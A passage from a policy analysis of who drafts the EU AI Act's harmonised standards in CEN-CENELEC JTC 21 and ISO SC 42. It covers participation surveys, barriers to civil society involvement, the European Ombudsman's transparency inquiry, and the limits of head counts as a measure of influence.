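No comparable count exists for SC 42. The most recent figures the Observatory found for ISO came from a 2004 study, 13 years before SC 42 was created. In those figures, industry and consultants made up half the participants and academics less than a tenth. For SC 42 itself, the Observatory could report only who held the main posts. In January 2025 a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired the committee, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia were among those leading working groups. People who knew both committees said that SC 42 was much less diverse than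 JTC 21.

White and Larsson (2025) draw on such figures in *Standards development for the EU AI Act*, slides from Lund University, to argue that academics should participate much more. Any Lund employee can get involved, because the university's AI network has supported membership of the Swedish committee. They also describe civil society involvement as low, but they list the Observatory's report among their references, so this is not fully independent evidence.

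### A survey with the opposite result

From 14 to 31 March 2025, the Task Group on Inclusiveness surveyed JTC 21's members and experts. According to ETUC, the questionnaire covered nationality, gender and the interests participants represent, and the group planned to compare the answers with plenary attendance records.

The group presented the results to JTC 21 that November, along with data on participants' experience, time commitments and familiarity with the AI Act and fundamental rights. The figures are on CEN and CENELEC's closed platform. The European Commission has made one finding public: civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts.

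This is hard to reconcile with the Observatory's count, in which academia and civil society made up 25 per cent of the names, or 45 per cent even if all 29 people without a category are added. It also differs from the Commission's own acknowledgement in January 2025 that industry "still represents the majority of participants". The list of members doesn't show their employers, so that statement was presumably an impression and not a count.

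The word "independents" could account for the difference. If the 29 people without a category were all from outside industry, and seven of the 24 consultants described themselves as independent, the Observatory's sample would also show a narrow majority outside industry. A consultant who works alone may still have a technology company as a client. The Observatory's sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office.

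Uneven response rates may also have skewed the survey, since people who care about inclusiveness are probably more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. Suppose JTC 21 had 200 experts, 110 from companies and consultancies and 90 from elsewhere. If 40 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second answered, the second group would supply 54 of the 98 responses, or 55 per cent, despite being 45 per cent of the experts. The Commission gives no response rate, so we can't tell how large this effect was.

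Attendance figures don't settle who shapes the text. According to ETUC, about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the Copenhagen plenary in November 2025. ETUC names six non-profit or small-business organisations that took part but doesn't break down the total. Plenaries also attract different people from working groups, where experts write the text. In *Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context*, Hallensleben (2025), then the committee's chair, counted about 200 experts in JTC 21 itself and more than 1,000 at national level. No published survey covers the national experts, although a researcher's comment usually has to go through them first.

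### What kept civil society out in 2023, and what has changed

Interviews can help explain why some groups are scarce. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, draws on interviews with people from JTC 21's working groups and others with experience of standards, as well as workshops and polls with civil society organisations. Most of the experts named the time commitment, the opacity and complexity of the process, and the dominance of industry as serious barriers.

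Her sample was small, partly because the experts' names were secret, and she called the research inconclusive. Most people at the civil society workshop knew too little about European standards or AI to feel confident contributing actively. This limited her data but also illustrates the problem she was studying.

Galvagna made three proposals for widening participation, and the EU has acted on two of them to some extent:

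| Proposal in 2023 | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Add more kinds of organisation to Annex III and increase their funding | Still four organisations in February 2026; funding grew between 2015 and 2023 |
| Fund more individual experts through StandICT | StandICT supports experts, and the Commission has added grants for recruiting others from civil society, academia and small firms |
| Create or fund a central hub | No single hub, but the Task Group on Inclusiveness does some of this work |

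Besides publishing its newsletter, the Task Group held an online workshop with the AI Standards Hub in April 2025, where the editors of the risk management standard explained its structure to civil society groups and heard their views. The workshop was by invitation only, but it let outsiders speak directly to the people drafting the text without joining a committee.

Learning the system still takes a long time. A non-profit expert told the Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents. AFNOR, the French national body, has begun developing training for current and future JTC 21 members, and in late 2025 it was asking people which obstacles they had faced. An evaluation that the European Commission published in June 2025 found that the Annex III organisations still struggled with long procedures, costs and a lack of skills, much the same barriers as in 2023.

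Galvagna doubted that wider participation would be enough. The AI Act leaves some political questions open, such as how much risk to people's rights is acceptable, and she thought a standards committee lacked the legitimacy to answer them. More seats for safety researchers could improve the tests in a standard but would not give the committee authority to decide what failure rate society should accept.

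### The trade unions on their own rights

ETUC has a guaranteed place in JTC 21, so its view helps test whether access is the main obstacle. Its staff presented that view to committee officers in January 2026, and the presentation is included in CEN and CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026). They were happy with their automatic right to take part, which they do not have at ISO. They put much less value on the right to give a formal opinion on a draft, which they called "nice to have".

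Earlier in the same slides, CEN and CENELEC explained that an Annex III organisation gives a favourable or unfavourable opinion on a draft at the enquiry and again at the formal vote. All voters can see the opinion while the ballot is open, and it appears with the results, but it does not count towards the outcome. It can therefore change a standard only if it persuades national bodies to vote differently or the committee to amend the text.

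ETUC said it makes very limited use of this right, so its verdict may be correct but rests on few attempts. Someone with access to the ballots could test the verdict by checking whether drafts with an unfavourable opinion received more negative votes than similar drafts without one.

Money and staff seem to be a bigger constraint. ETUC has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time employees for standards of every kind, from machinery to face masks, and 14 to 17 experts in technical committees. It pointed out that it doesn't have the 34 experts it would need to send one to each national body that votes. Before joining a project, it asks whether it can afford to stay for several years. ETUC has to find funding to take part, while companies can earn back the cost through their products.

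The European Commission gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for this work, and the four Annex III organisations together receive about €4.2 million for all subjects. According to the Commission's evaluation, EU funding covers most of their costs of taking part. This is consistent with ETUC's account, since ETUC can keep its costs within its grant by staying out of projects it can't afford.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

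On 16 July 2025 the Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission was letting private bodies write AI standards without enough transparency or balance. The complaint relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor their development in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to such standards.

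The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September, put detailed questions to the Commission and asked to inspect its documents. The European Commission replied in February 2026:

| What the Observatory wanted | The Commission's answer |
|---|---|
| Publish the experts' affiliations | The platform shows only which national body appointed each expert |
| Make consultants name their clients | Rules modelled on the Commission's own expert groups would not suit standards work |
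| Publish minutes and working documents | Drafts have no legal effect, and releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests |
| Represent society's interests better | Grants, outreach to national authorities and reporting duties already serve this aim |

The Commission's main argument was that standardisation is a private, market-driven activity based on consensus, and that public control comes from the checks around it. It pointed to its own review of standards before they are cited, the possibility of formal objections afterwards, and a report that CEN and CENELEC must send it every six months, which covers who is taking part. It also argued that companies should have a central role because they have the technical expertise and will be the main users of the standards.

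These checks have had an effect. The cybersecurity draft, for example, was rewritten after a Commission review. But a check before citation can only establish whether a standard meets the AI Act's requirements. If a working group rejects a researcher's robustness test in favour of a weaker one that still meets the law, the Commission has no reason to refuse the standard, and the public never learns that the group turned down a better test.

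The Commission's argument against applying its expert-group rules to the committee was weaker. Members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the Commission reasonably said that this would exclude the companies that make AI systems. But a consultant could name a client and stay on the committee, so the objection doesn't apply to the part of the complaint about consultants' clients.

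In a letter of 30 April, reproduced in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work, but she was not satisfied about agendas, minutes and the list of participants. She noted that the court had ruled on finished standards but had not decided whether the public interest could also require access to drafting documents. She asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

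The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November, finding no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She considered that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of their work before approving it, and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures, and made a series of suggestions.

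Two days later the European Ombudsman announced the outcome under a headline that mentioned only the request for more transparency. The headline could easily mislead readers into thinking that the Observatory had won, but the Ombudsman made no finding against the Commission, and the suggestions are not binding. The decision doesn't establish whether companies dominate the drafting, because the inquiry covered the Commission's conduct and not the history of individual clauses.

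In its February 2026 reply, the Commission could still say that no harmonised standard for the AI Act had been cited in the Official Journal, and so none was part of EU law. That changed in October, when EN 18286 was cited. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards with legal effect, so a researcher can now request the finished text without buying it. By the Commission's reasoning, the comments and earlier drafts remain confidential.

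### Why seats are not the same as influence

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a head count can predict little about the outcome. Insiders told the Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed for this international standard to serve as the AI Act's quality management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited it in SC 42 and was also its editor in JTC 21. But JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 for that purpose instead.

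They may still have gained something. One expert said the group went through ISO/IEC 42001 line by line and kept to it where it could, so some of that standard's wording may survive in EN 18286. The argument also delayed the start of the work by more than a year, which some interviewees thought suited companies that preferred international standards.

The definition of risk is a stronger reason to worry about who is absent. An expert who worked in both SC 42 and JTC 21 said that ISO's definition would have let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own profit. The expert said nobody in SC 42 challenged this until JTC 21 had to apply the definition under the AI Act. If that is right, the flaw lasted because nobody on the committee objected, and a record of comments would not have revealed it either.

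The low number of civil society participants doesn't prove that good comments fail. The Observatory listed 13, but that count doesn't show how many of their working-group proposals were accepted. Some of them told the Observatory that they were making a positive difference to the protection of rights.

Even acceptance rates could mislead if they combine different types of comment. Suppose a group accepts 90 per cent of editorial comments, such as corrections to grammar, and 20 per cent of technical ones, whoever sends them. If company experts submit 150 editorial and 50 technical comments, the group accepts 145 of the 200, or about 73 per cent. If researchers submit 40 comments, all technical, it accepts eight, or 20 per cent. The gap looks like bias, although the group treated both sides identically. A fair comparison would have to separate the types of comment, and preferably also judge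 how large a change each would make.

To link a participant to a sentence, someone would need several records together:

| Record | What it would add | Who can see it now |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' employers and consultants' clients | Whose interests a proposal served | Nobody has a complete public list |
| National committees' files | Which member wrote a comment that a country submitted | Probably only that committee |
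| Comments with the drafting group's answers | What the group accepted or refused, and why | National bodies and committee participants |
| Successive drafts | Whether and when the wording changed | Committee participants; the public can get the enquiry draft and the final text |
| Working group minutes | Changes that people agreed on in discussion | Committee participants |

The first record matters most when one company has staff in several delegations. An expert described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands and voice similar opinions, though they all had the same line manager. Minutes that list only names and countries would make this look like broad support.

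CEN and CENELEC could publish much of this without naming anyone. For each of the 1,288 comments on EN 18286, they could list the clause, the type of comment, the kind of organisation it came from and the group's answer. The answers already exist, so most of the extra work would be asking the national bodies who wrote each comment.
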